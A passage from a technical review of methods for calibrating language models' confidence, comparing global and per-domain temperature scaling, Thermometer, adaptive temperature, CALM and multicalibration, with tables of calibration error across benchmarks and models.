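| Task | Options | Accuracy | ECE before | Implied confidence | ECE after a temperature for that task or question type |
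|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant intents | 150 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 99.8% | 0.034 |
| Workflow decisions | 2–5 | 0.742 | 0.244 | 98.6% | 0.064 |
| Politeness of a request | 3 | 0.661 | 0.329 | 99.0% | 0.101 |
| Whether a speaker holds power | 2 | 0.612 | 0.384 | 99.6% | 0.047 |
| Whether a conversation will turn hostile | 2 | 0.588 | 0.408 | 99.6% | 0.066 |
| Emotion in a post | 6 | 0.474 | 0.517 | 99.1% | 0.106 |

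Gemma's confidence was near 100% on all six tasks, while its accuracy ranged from 47% to 94%. One temperature could still fit all six if the gaps between the logits were much larger where the model is usually right. The gaps were somewhat larger on intents, where the model gave its top option a probability of at least 0.999 in 96% of cases, compared with 78% on the workflow questions. It is unclear whether that difference is large enough, because every task in the table had at least one temperature of its own.

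### When confidence carries little information

On the social-science tasks, where confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, separate temperatures left the eight decision models with an ECE between 0.031 and 0.105 on individual tasks. With the four tasks pooled, the ECE was 0.026 to 0.038. Rafe and Das attribute the lower pooled figures to cancellation between tasks.

Sampling noise explains the per-task ECE values about as well. Each task has roughly 500 questions, sorted into ten bins of 50. A perfectly calibrated model with an accuracy near 55% would still have an expected ECE of about 0.056 on one task and 0.028 on all four pooled. The decision models' averages were 0.060 and 0.032. The highest single value, 0.105, probably reflects real calibration error, but most of the others are no larger than chance would produce.

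These low errors do not make the confidences useful. One decision model, this-that-model-1.0, correctly predicted whether conversations would turn hostile 51.6% of the time, with an implied confidence of 98%. If it gave every answer that confidence, it would need a temperature of about 62 to match its confidence to its accuracy. Rafe and Das searched only up to 20, which would leave the confidence at 55%. Several fits on the social-science tasks reached that limit, which means that the log loss was still falling as the probabilities approached an even split.

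At a very high fitted temperature, the model is nearly calibrated only because its confidence is about 50% every time, which does not help software pick out the reliable answers. On the pooled social-science tasks, every decision model was wrong on at least a fifth of the most confident tenth of its answers. A very high fitted temperature therefore suggests that the model knows little about the task, and applying that temperature to another task could remove useful information from the model's confidence there.

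### One temperature for seven moderation tests

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compares different kinds of content moderation judgement in a fixed answer format. It turns seven safety benchmarks into the same two-option question, whether or not to flag a text as unsafe. The topics include insults in dialogue, attempts to trick a chatbot, moral judgements, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Each benchmark contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful.

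Hu fitted one temperature for each of six instruction-tuned models on a random half of the pooled items and measured ECE on the other half. The results are averaged over 20 random splits. The last two columns of the table are from a different test, where each model decides half the items and a person reviews the rest. Under "pooled", the model decides the half of all items it is most confident about, and under "within", it decides the most confident half of each benchmark.

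| Model | T | Pooled ECE before → after | ECE by benchmark, before | Error rate, pooled | Error rate, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 0.057–0.225 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 0.096–0.228 | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 0.105–0.303 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 0.108–0.287 | 12.0% | 12.2% |
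| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 0.039–0.446 | 24.7% | 19.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 0.218–0.470 | 33.2% | 29.9% |

For the first four models, temperatures between 5.7 and 8.1 cut the pooled error by a factor of 3.5 to 6. Little measurable pooled error remains, since even a calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 to 0.04 on 700 items by chance. However, Hu reports the error for each benchmark only before scaling, and errors in opposite directions on different benchmarks could cancel out in the pooled figures.

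Qwen2.5-7B shows how large the hidden errors could be. Its implied confidence was 99% or more on both BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful and harmless exchanges, and XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, but its accuracy was about 69% on BeaverTails and 90% on XSTest. If its logits were equally far apart on every benchmark, the global temperature would bring its confidence to about 80% on all of them. The model would then be overconfident by about 11 points on BeaverTails and underconfident by about 10 on XSTest.

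The last two columns offer a partial check. If a single temperature calibrated a model on every benchmark, an answer with 0.9 confidence would be equally reliable on all of them, and keeping the most confident answers overall would give the lowest possible error rate. For OLMo, choosing answers within each benchmark gave a clearly lower error rate (19.3%) than choosing them overall (24.7%). The same confidence must therefore correspond to different accuracy on different benchmarks, which no single temperature can correct. Llama shows a smaller difference in the same direction. The other four models pass the check or miss it by an amount that chance could explain, but passing does not prove that they are calibrated on each benchmark.

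Llama's remaining error of 0.118 probably has another cause, its preference for flagging. It flagged 85% of the harmless items, and a temperature cannot change which option a model prefers. Some of these preferences depend on which letter labels each option. With "flag" as option A, OLMo missed 80% of the immoral actions in the moral-judgement test and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%. Correcting this would require a shift toward one of the letters, as in the earlier example of a bias toward option A.

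### "None of the above" and yes-or-no judgements

Much of the early work on answer formats used base models. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of MMLU questions with "none of the above", which lowered accuracy and made calibration much worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. A model can answer an ordinary multiple-choice question just by comparing the listed answers, but here it must also judge whether any of them is right.

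Newer models still differ widely in how often they choose a "none of these" option when it is correct. Rafe and Das added an "out of scope" option to the 150 intents and included 200 requests that fitted none of them. Qwen3.6-27B, a chat model, chose the new option for 86% of those requests when they read its answer from the label probabilities. The commercial decision model Jev chose it for 59%, and four open decision models each chose it for at most 17%. Raising the temperature cannot correct the underuse of this specific option, because it also gives more probability to every other unlikely option.

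The base models were better calibrated on true-or-false questions. Kadavath and colleagues paired each question with its correct answer or a random wrong one and asked whether the answer was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. It had more trouble judging its own answers. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50% without solved examples, but became reasonably well calibrated with 20. The right correction can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the question type.

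Post-trained models can need very different corrections for answer letters and for true-or-false judgements. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested both formats on MMLU, asking for a separate true-or-false judgement on each of the four options. The base version of Gemma 3 (4B) had an ECE of 0.021 on the judgements and 0.062 on the letters. After post-training, these rose to 0.655 and 0.421. The post-trained Llama 3.1 (70B) had almost the same ECE on both, at 0.113 for judgements and 0.109 for letters.

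A true-or-false judgement has only two possible replies, so raising the temperature moves their probabilities toward 50% but never past it. If a model gives a wrong option a 90% chance of being true, no temperature can bring that below 50%, even though only one option in four is right.

The words "yes" and "no" can also distort a model's answers. Rafe and Das attached "yes" to the description of the negative answer and "no" to the description of the positive one, leaving the descriptions unchanged. On the yes-or-no workflow questions, Jev changed half of its answers, and its probabilities then ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than not. Gemma-4-31B changed 17% of its answers. Changing the temperature cannot correct a reversed ranking, but neutral labels reduced Jev's answer changes to almost the level of its ordinary variation between runs.

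### The model's own answer or the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how one part of a conversation's format, who appears to have given the answer, affects a model's confidence. They placed the same answer either in the model's previous turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On MMLU they did this with all four options, so many of the answers attributed to the model were ones it would not have chosen. All six models were post-trained.

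The models were more confident in answers shown as their own, however the researchers measured confidence. The average difference was 18 points for stated percentages, 16 for the probability of "true", and 27 for a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Calibration error was also higher for own answers, by 0.10 to 0.26 depending on the measure. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with confidence differences of 8 to 22 points.

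The size of the effect varied by question type and model. For the probability of "true", it averaged 20 points on school mathematics, 9 on questions about popular misconceptions and 8 on MMLU questions without listed options. On the multiple-choice version, it ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 (30B) to 31 for Gemma 3 (4B).

A 16-point difference in confidence can require a very different temperature. Suppose answers are right 60% of the time, and the model assigns "true" a probability of 0.70 when an answer is presented as the user's and 0.86 when it is presented as the model's own. Calibration requires T = 2.1 in the first case and T = 4.5 in the second. Using 2.1 for both would leave the model overconfident by 10 points in answers presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which reduced the error without any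 fitting. An evaluator who does this should also fit any temperature with the answers presented that way.

### Open answers and written reasoning

For open-ended questions, evaluators often measure a model's confidence by sampling several answers and checking how many mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which compared three versions of Mistral-7B, found that base models are usually well calibrated by this measure, although they were trained only to predict the next token. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did asking for step-by-step reasoning.

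The paper argues that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, before writing anything, how often it would give each answer. It can do this for a question about a capital city, but for a long calculation it may have to do the work before it can tell which answers its attempts will reach. Pretraining then puts little direct pressure on the model to give each final answer as often as that answer is correct. Reasoning can therefore harm calibration even without preference tuning.

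Reasoning before answering changes what the answer letter's probability means. Suppose a model reasons its way to A in 60 of 100 attempts and to B in 40, and each time assigns its final letter a probability of 0.99. If A is correct, the model's accuracy is 60%. The 0.99 reflects only that the letter follows from the reasoning above it, so there is no particular reason to expect a temperature fitted on direct answers to suit it.

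Tests of models that reason before answering give mixed results. Rafe and Das had Qwen3.6-27B state a probability for each option, with and without reasoning first. On the workflow questions, the stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.129 with reasoning and 0.126 without. The label probabilities without reasoning had an ECE of 0.061. On the assistant intents, the stated probabilities without reasoning had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.023, but the researchers' software could not read the format of more than a quarter of those replies.

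In Hu's moderation tests, a version of Llama 3.1 (8B) trained on another model's written reasoning had an ECE of 0.109 on its final letter, compared with 0.368 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version answering directly. It was also more accurate (82% compared with 54%). The models differ in training as well as in format, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

Learned predictors of correctness can also be miscalibrated on tasks they weren't trained on. Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to predict whether they would answer an open-ended question correctly. A predictor trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia but mostly underconfident on other tasks. Adding arithmetic, programming and word prediction to the training changed its error on school mathematics from underconfidence to overconfidence, though neither version had been trained on school mathematics.

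### Confident phrases at high temperature

When a model expresses confidence in ordinary phrases, the only temperature an evaluator can easily change is the sampling temperature. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) prompted nine models, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude, to answer MMLU questions and express their level of confidence. Phrases such as "I'm certain" appeared in 20% of the answers and hedges such as "I'm not sure" in 14%. The confidently worded answers were right only 53% of the time, and the hedged ones 32%.

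The researchers then raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, and the models still preferred confident phrases. They reported no figures for this test, but the result is unsurprising because a higher temperature does not change which of two competing words is more likely.

GPT-3 used more confident phrases than hedges only after RLHF. The base version and a version with supervised tuning both used more hedges. A public reward model gave hedged openings an average score of −1.9, confident ones 0.8 and plain statements 4.0. In the human preference data used to train that reward model, people chose hedged answers less often than confident or plain ones, and did not favour confident phrases over plain statements.

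## Trials of finer corrections

If a correction that takes the domain into account gives a lower log loss on fresh questions than a single temperature does, the difference is error that the single temperature left. The difference is only a lower bound on that error, because the finer correction may itself be poor. ECE can be compared in roughly the same way, although sampling noise inflates it for both corrections.

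The gain measures differences between domains only if the two corrections are otherwise identical. Researchers have often changed the fitting data, the loss or the shape of the correction at the same time. Many of the trials date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now old.

### Predicting a temperature for each subject

In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022), Yu and colleagues proposed an early method for image models. They fit a temperature in each known domain, then fit a linear model that predicts these temperatures from an input's features. The linear model can then set a temperature for an input from a new domain with no labelled data. This should work when the new domain resembles one or more of the known ones.

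Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, applied a similar idea to language models. A small network ψ reads the language model's internal state φ(x) after each question and outputs a temperature. The temperature for a whole task is the average over N unlabelled questions from it:

$$T=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n))$$

ψ is trained on tasks with known answers. For each task, the outputs are averaged over a batch of questions to give a temperature, and ψ is adjusted to lower the log loss at that temperature. A mild penalty favours temperatures near 1.

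Their main test used Llama-2-Chat (7B), which Meta had tuned with RLHF. For each of MMLU's 57 subjects, they trained Thermometer on the other 56 and tested it on that subject. They compared it with a single temperature fitted on the same 56 subjects and a temperature fitted to the test subject's own labels. The table gives averages over the 57 subjects.

| Correction | ECE | Gap in the worst bin | Log loss |
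|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.482 | 1.760 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.344 | 1.253 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.304 | 1.220 |
| The subject's own temperature | 0.062 | 0.298 | 1.205 |

The single temperature reduced log loss by 91% as much as separate temperatures did. Thermometer improved on the single temperature by 0.033 in log loss and about 4 points of ECE, so at least that much error was still correctable. Sampling noise does not explain the difference, because chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.08 on a subject of average size, which is close to Thermometer's result and well below the single temperature's 0.119.

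This comparison is unusually clean because both corrections are temperatures and were fitted on the same 56 subjects. It is good evidence that one temperature leaves real differences between subjects in a preference-tuned model. The table gives no signed gaps, so it does not show which subjects remained overconfident. The model also dates from 2023.

Thermometer helped less on more varied tasks. On 23 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, its results for Llama-2-Chat differed from those of a single temperature by no more than noise. With FLAN-T5-XL, an instruction-tuned model of a different design, it had a lower ECE on 20 of the 23 tasks.

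Shen and colleagues also tested free-form questions, for which Llama-2-Chat judged its own answers with "yes" or "no". Across six test sets, average ECE was 0.127 without correction, 0.071 with one temperature, 0.065 with Thermometer and 0.029 with each set's own temperature. Using each set's own temperature thus removed more than half of the error left by the single temperature, but Thermometer's predictions removed little of it. Comparing the single temperature only with Thermometer would therefore understate how much error could still be corrected.

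They also tried giving each question its own predicted temperature instead of averaging over the task. This was slightly but consistently worse.

### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for every token. They added one network layer that takes the model's last internal state and outputs a positive number, then multiplied all the logits for the next token by that number. Multiplying by 0.5 is the same as setting T = 2.

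They trained the layer on a general collection of instructions and answers, with a loss that depends on whether the model's top token is correct. If it is, they use the ordinary log loss; otherwise, the target is an equal probability for every token, which pushes confidence down.

They tested three models they describe as RLHF-tuned. Each cell below gives the ECE without correction, with one temperature fitted on the same instruction data, and with the adaptive method.

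| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat (7B) | 0.298, 0.270, 0.125 | 0.221, 0.187, 0.069 | 0.507, 0.492, 0.197 |
| Llama-2-Chat (13B) | 0.228, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.150, 0.065, 0.061 | 0.484, 0.443, 0.192 |
| Qwen-Chat (7B) | 0.141, 0.093, 0.050 | 0.272, 0.269, 0.254 | 0.372, 0.313, 0.165 |

Much of these apparent gains comes from a weak baseline. In ordinary prose, few tokens carry a fact or an answer, so a temperature fitted on prose mostly suits the other tokens. Shen and colleagues fitted a temperature on exam questions, which cut the 7B Llama model's average subject ECE from 0.260 to 0.119. That is about as good as the adaptive method's 0.125, even though averaging by subject prevents errors in different subjects from cancelling.

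The loss also accounts for part of the gain. When Xie and colleagues trained the adaptive layer with the ordinary log loss, its ECE on MMLU was 0.226. Only about 30% of the improvement over the single temperature remains when both use the same kind of loss. Even that part may come from differences in difficulty rather than subject, and because the ECE pools all of MMLU, it doesn't measure calibration in any one subject.

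A lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities. For the 13B model on TriviaQA, the adaptive method lowered ECE from 0.065 to 0.061 but raised the mean squared error of the confidences from 0.185 to 0.200.

### Fitting on one kind of data and testing on another

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one dataset rarely suits another, and that developers should change the model instead. They used the same four model families as Xiao and colleagues (2025). Three were tuned with DPO, and the fourth, Vicuna, was apparently tuned with supervised fine-tuning.

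Their method, CALM, is bilevel, meaning that it has two nested levels. The inner level trains the model's weights on questions with known answers, using a loss that gives every token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and constant. The outer level adjusts those multipliers and constants to make the predictions on separate questions as spread out as possible, without using the answers to those questions. The inner level stops the outer one from flattening every prediction, because the weights must still fit the known answers. Solving this exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so they approximate the solution with ordinary gradient steps.

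The table shows pooled ECE on a mixture of MMLU, medical and science questions. The fitting data were Alpaca, a set of general instructions, for the first two columns after "None", and multiple-choice questions like those in the test for the last two.

| Model | None | Temperature, Alpaca | CALM, Alpaca | Temperature, matching questions | CALM, matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
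| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

The two temperature columns support the claim that the fitting data matter. For the Tulu model, the Alpaca temperature made calibration worse, while the matching one reduced the error to about the level expected by chance. OLMo 2 needed almost no adjustment between the two temperatures. But Alpaca consists of written answers and the test requires letters, so the comparison changes both the answer format and the subject matter.

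With matching questions, a single temperature beat CALM on all four models, so it worked well on a mixture of exams, at least by pooled ECE. Its result for the Tulu model is much better than the 0.113 that Xiao and colleagues found on a similar mixture, so the test set-up matters a good deal.

CALM's advantage is in transfer from Alpaca, where it beat the temperature on three models. But Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%, and the results for Mistral and Tulu varied noticeably between training runs. Because CALM can change the answers, its gain doesn't measure only the miscalibration that the temperature left. Jin and colleagues also trained CALM on one set of open-ended questions and tested it on another. Average calibration error was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the uncorrected models, but they did not include a temperature in that comparison.

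### Forming groups for multicalibration

The methods above adjust the probabilities of all the options or tokens, while multicalibration methods usually adjust one number, the confidence that an answer is right. Multicalibration methods also need a list of groups, which users don't supply when they ask a chatbot a question.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) groups prompts in two ways. In clustering, a separate network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and an algorithm groups prompts whose lists are close. In self-annotation, the language model answers yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. Each "yes" puts the prompt in a group, so groups can overlap. Annotated groups are easier to understand, but answering the extra questions takes time whenever the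 model is in use.

They found that the usual patching algorithm overfits, because a cell may hold few examples. Their improved version patches larger sets, such as all of a group's answers above a given confidence. It also stretches and shifts the confidences in a set instead of adding a constant to them. It stops when the squared error on separate questions no longer falls. They tested it on three supervised instruction-tuned models and one base model.

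Liu and Wu (2024) studied long answers in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. They asked two post-trained models, Llama-2-Chat (7B) and Mistral-7B-Instruct, for biographies of 8,541 people and used a language model to split the biographies into claims and check them. They used public data to group the people by attributes such as sex, and by pairs of attributes, which gave 77 overlapping groups. One measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked about a claim.

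Their best correction starts from the log-odds that a claim is true, multiplies them by one number and adds a constant for each group the claim belongs to:

$$\text{corrected log-odds}=\lambda_0+\lambda_1\,\text{log-odds}+\sum_{g}\lambda_g\,[\text{claim is in group } g]$$

Without the last term, this is Platt scaling, an older method that uses one multiplier and one constant for all the data. Removing the constant too gives temperature scaling, with λ₁ equal to 1/T. Platt scaling can therefore stand in for a global temperature, though it is slightly more flexible.

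Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) report the most recent trial in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, reason in writing before answering questions from four benchmarks. They clustered the prompts into topic groups, with 39 groups for MMLU. They also had a larger model answer ten questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or treated two answers as plausible.

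### Average and worst-group error

All three trials report squared calibration error. The table gives its square root in percentage points, which can be read as a typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The global correction is a multiplier and a constant for Detommaso and for Liu and Wu. For Fedorova, it is histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. The group-aware results for Fedorova use only topics as groups.

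| Trial | Global, average group | Global, worst group | Group-aware, average group | Group-aware, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detommaso, four models, MMLU | 16 | 26 | 15 | 25 |
| Liu and Wu, Llama-2-Chat | 8 | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| Liu and Wu, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9 | 27 | 4 | 8 |
| Fedorova, MMLU | 10 | 25 | 9 | 18 |
| Fedorova, MMLU-Pro | 16 | 36 | 12 | 26 |
| Fedorova, TriviaQA | 15 | 29 | 12 | 21 |
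| Fedorova, PopQA | 20 | 66 | 9 | 30 |

The biographies are the clearest example of a small overall error hiding large ones. After Platt scaling, Llama-2-Chat's typical gap was about 2 points across all claims but 25 in the worst group. Adding the group constants reduced the worst-group gap to 8 points and also improved the overall result. Unlike MMLU subjects, most of these groups probably contain many claims, so noise is less of a concern.

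On MMLU, the average topic in the Qwen3-8B test had only about 160 answers. At that size, chance could produce a typical gap of up to 8 or 9 points, so the 10-point gap left by the global correction is mostly noise. Even if all 39 topics were well calibrated, the worst one would look bad by chance. Noise cannot explain the 66-point gap on PopQA, a benchmark of facts about people and things, many of them obscure.

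That gap is almost certainly underconfidence. Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of the PopQA questions correctly, and the global correction kept most confidences fairly close to that figure. When confidence is that low, it can differ from accuracy by 66 points only on a topic where the model is usually right. If a provider hid answers below 50% confidence, users would lose many correct answers on that topic.

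Grouping by written reasoning as well as topic made the confidences more accurate. On MMLU, their mean squared error was 0.137 after the global correction, 0.127 with topic groups and 0.112 with both topic and reasoning groups. Across the four benchmarks, adding reasoning groups lowered the error by 4.5% to 15%. Average and worst-topic calibration stayed about the same, so the gain came from reducing errors within topics.

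Fedorova and colleagues give an example from computer security. After correction by topic, answers with confidences between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%. But accuracy was 50% when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible and 91% otherwise. The example includes fewer than a hundred answers, but the difference is too large to be noise alone.

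Correcting by reasoning group, without any information about topics, improved both the average calibration across topics and the calibration of the worst topic on all four benchmarks, compared with the global correction. Some apparent differences between topics may therefore come from how often the model hesitates in each one.

### When simple recalibration does as well

The first row of the table is contrary evidence. For the four models that Detommaso and colleagues tested, the global correction was nearly as good as multicalibration, both on average and on the worst topic. On MMLU, the global correction reduced the mean squared error from 0.305 to 0.228, and the best group-aware method reduced it only slightly further, to 0.224. On MathQA, the two methods did equally well. The plain patching algorithm did worse than the global correction, with a typical gap of 20 points on the average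 topic. None of these models was preference-tuned, as far as their documentation shows.

*When Is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen et al., 2024) raised the same doubt more generally. Patching requires labelled data that could have been used for training. According to the summary in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026), on some tasks and for some collections of groups, ordinary training on all the data, combined with a simple calibration method such as isotonic regression, gave better multicalibration than training on part of the data and patching with the rest.

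The objection is strongest when someone trains a model from scratch for one task, with few labels and a loss that favours calibration. It is weaker for a preference-tuned chat model, because the last training stage did not favour calibration and a few thousand more labels would add almost nothing to its pretraining. There is still a choice between patching and further training, since light supervised tuning on exam questions also repaired the Tulu model's calibration in the 2025 study by Xiao and colleagues.

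Globus-Harris and Livni Navon address one reason patching can give poor results. The standard algorithm rounds predictions to a fixed set of values in every iteration, and the user has to choose the spacing of those values in advance. If the values are too close together, each cell holds too few examples, and if they are too far apart, errors cancel inside a cell.

They analyse a method that rounds only once, at the end. In each round, a simple model a receives the question's features together with the current prediction, and its output becomes the next prediction:

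$$f_{t+1}(x)=a\bigl(x,f_t(x)\bigr)$$

The process stops when no available model lowers the squared error by more than a set amount. If the models can add a correction for any group, the result has the right average confidence in every group. If they can also limit the correction to a range of confidence, the result is multicalibrated after rounding. The user can try several spacings for the rounding without repeating the earlier steps.

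They also prove that the final rounding is generally necessary. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half the answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the right answers move to 0.5001 and the wrong ones to 0.4999, rounding is needed to remove the artefact this tiny change creates, which is that accuracy is now 100% at one confidence level and zero at the other.

The new method does not reduce the number of labels required. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say that the requirement now comes from the complexity of the models used in each round instead of from the rounding. Their work is theoretical, so it leaves open whether the method would beat a global temperature on a language model.

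### Costs

| Correction | Labels | Needed during use | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | One pooled set | Nothing | Logits or probabilities |
| Temperature per domain | A set for every domain | The domain | Logits or probabilities |
| Thermometer | Sets from many tasks, none from the new one | A batch of questions from one task | Internal states |
| Adaptive temperature | General instructions and answers | Nothing | Internal states |
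| CALM | General instructions or exam questions | Nothing | Weights |
| Multicalibration by topic | Checked answers from every group | Group membership | A confidence figure |
| Multicalibration with reasoning | Checked answers with their reasoning | A reading of the reasoning | A confidence figure and the reasoning |

Labelling is usually the main expense. Thermometer did better than a temperature fitted to the subject itself when the subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions, and worse when it had more. Thermometer needs a variety of training subjects, and its error fell sharply as their number rose from five to ten, then more slowly. DACA, which uses a base model as a guide, needs no labels, but the base model must be well calibrated.

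*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* shows how to estimate a group's calibration without full labels, using a sample of right answers, a sample of unchecked answers and the overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and law makes up 12% of all its questions but 10% of its confirmed right answers. Its accuracy in law is then 0.70 × 0.10/0.12, or about 58%, and comparing this with its mean confidence in law gives the signed gap. The method works only if the confirmed answers are a random sample of all the right ones. The paper developed it for general two-class predictions.

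Identifying a question's domain can be hard. In the Qwen3-8B test, 38% of the MMLU questions belonged to more than one topic group. A provider with a separate temperature for each group would have to choose one temperature for each of these questions, whereas multicalibration allows groups to overlap. Identifying the reasoning groups takes another model call for every answer, though simple features such as the length of the reasoning and the frequency of words like "perhaps" gave part of the benefit without the extra call.

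Corrections also become less reliable when the questions change. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one benchmark and applied them to another. This worked between similar benchmarks. A topic correction from MMLU cut the squared error on MMLU-Pro from 0.359 to 0.171. But a topic correction from PopQA, where most answers are wrong, raised the error on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432, and the global correction from PopQA did just as badly. Correcting by reasoning group alone gave an error of 0.240. Signs of hesitation seem to carry over between subjects better than the subjects' error rates do.

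Users of a commercial service normally cannot apply Thermometer or the adaptive method, because both need access to the model's internal states. For a developer, the methods require little extra computation. Thermometer slows the model by only about 0.5%, and a Thermometer trained on the 7B Llama-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B versions.

### An illustrative choice with 50 or 2,000 labels

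The numbers in this example are invented. A company has a model with a global temperature and is considering a separate one for law. Every law question has two options and the same logits. The global temperature leaves confidence at 75%, while true accuracy in law is 70%.

A temperature fitted only on law sets confidence to the accuracy measured on the labelled law questions. With n labels, that measurement has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/n), which raises log loss by about 1/(2n) on average.

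| | Global temperature | Law temperature, 50 labels | Law temperature, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in confidence | 5 points | 6.5 points | 1 point |
| Extra log loss | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.0003 |

With 50 labels, the company should keep the global temperature, because a separate one would add more error through noise than it removes. With 2,000, a separate temperature is clearly better. The two perform equally well at roughly 80 labels. Du and colleagues found a similar threshold in their decision models, where a temperature for each language began to outperform the English one between 50 and 100 labels.

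The company does not know that the gap is 5 points, and accuracy measured on 50 labels has a margin of error of about 13 points. It can instead move confidence only part of the way from the global value to the measured accuracy. If gaps of about 5 points are typical across its domains, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is 6.5 points, the best fraction is 5²/(5² + 6.5²), or 37%. If the model gets 33 of the 50 questions right, the company would lower confidence from 75% to about 72% rather than to 66%. The typical error is then 4 points, slightly better than keeping the global confidence or using the measured accuracy.

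The number of labels in each domain is what counts. If the company's 2,000 labels have to cover 57 subjects, each subject gets about 35, which puts the company back below the turning point in every subject.
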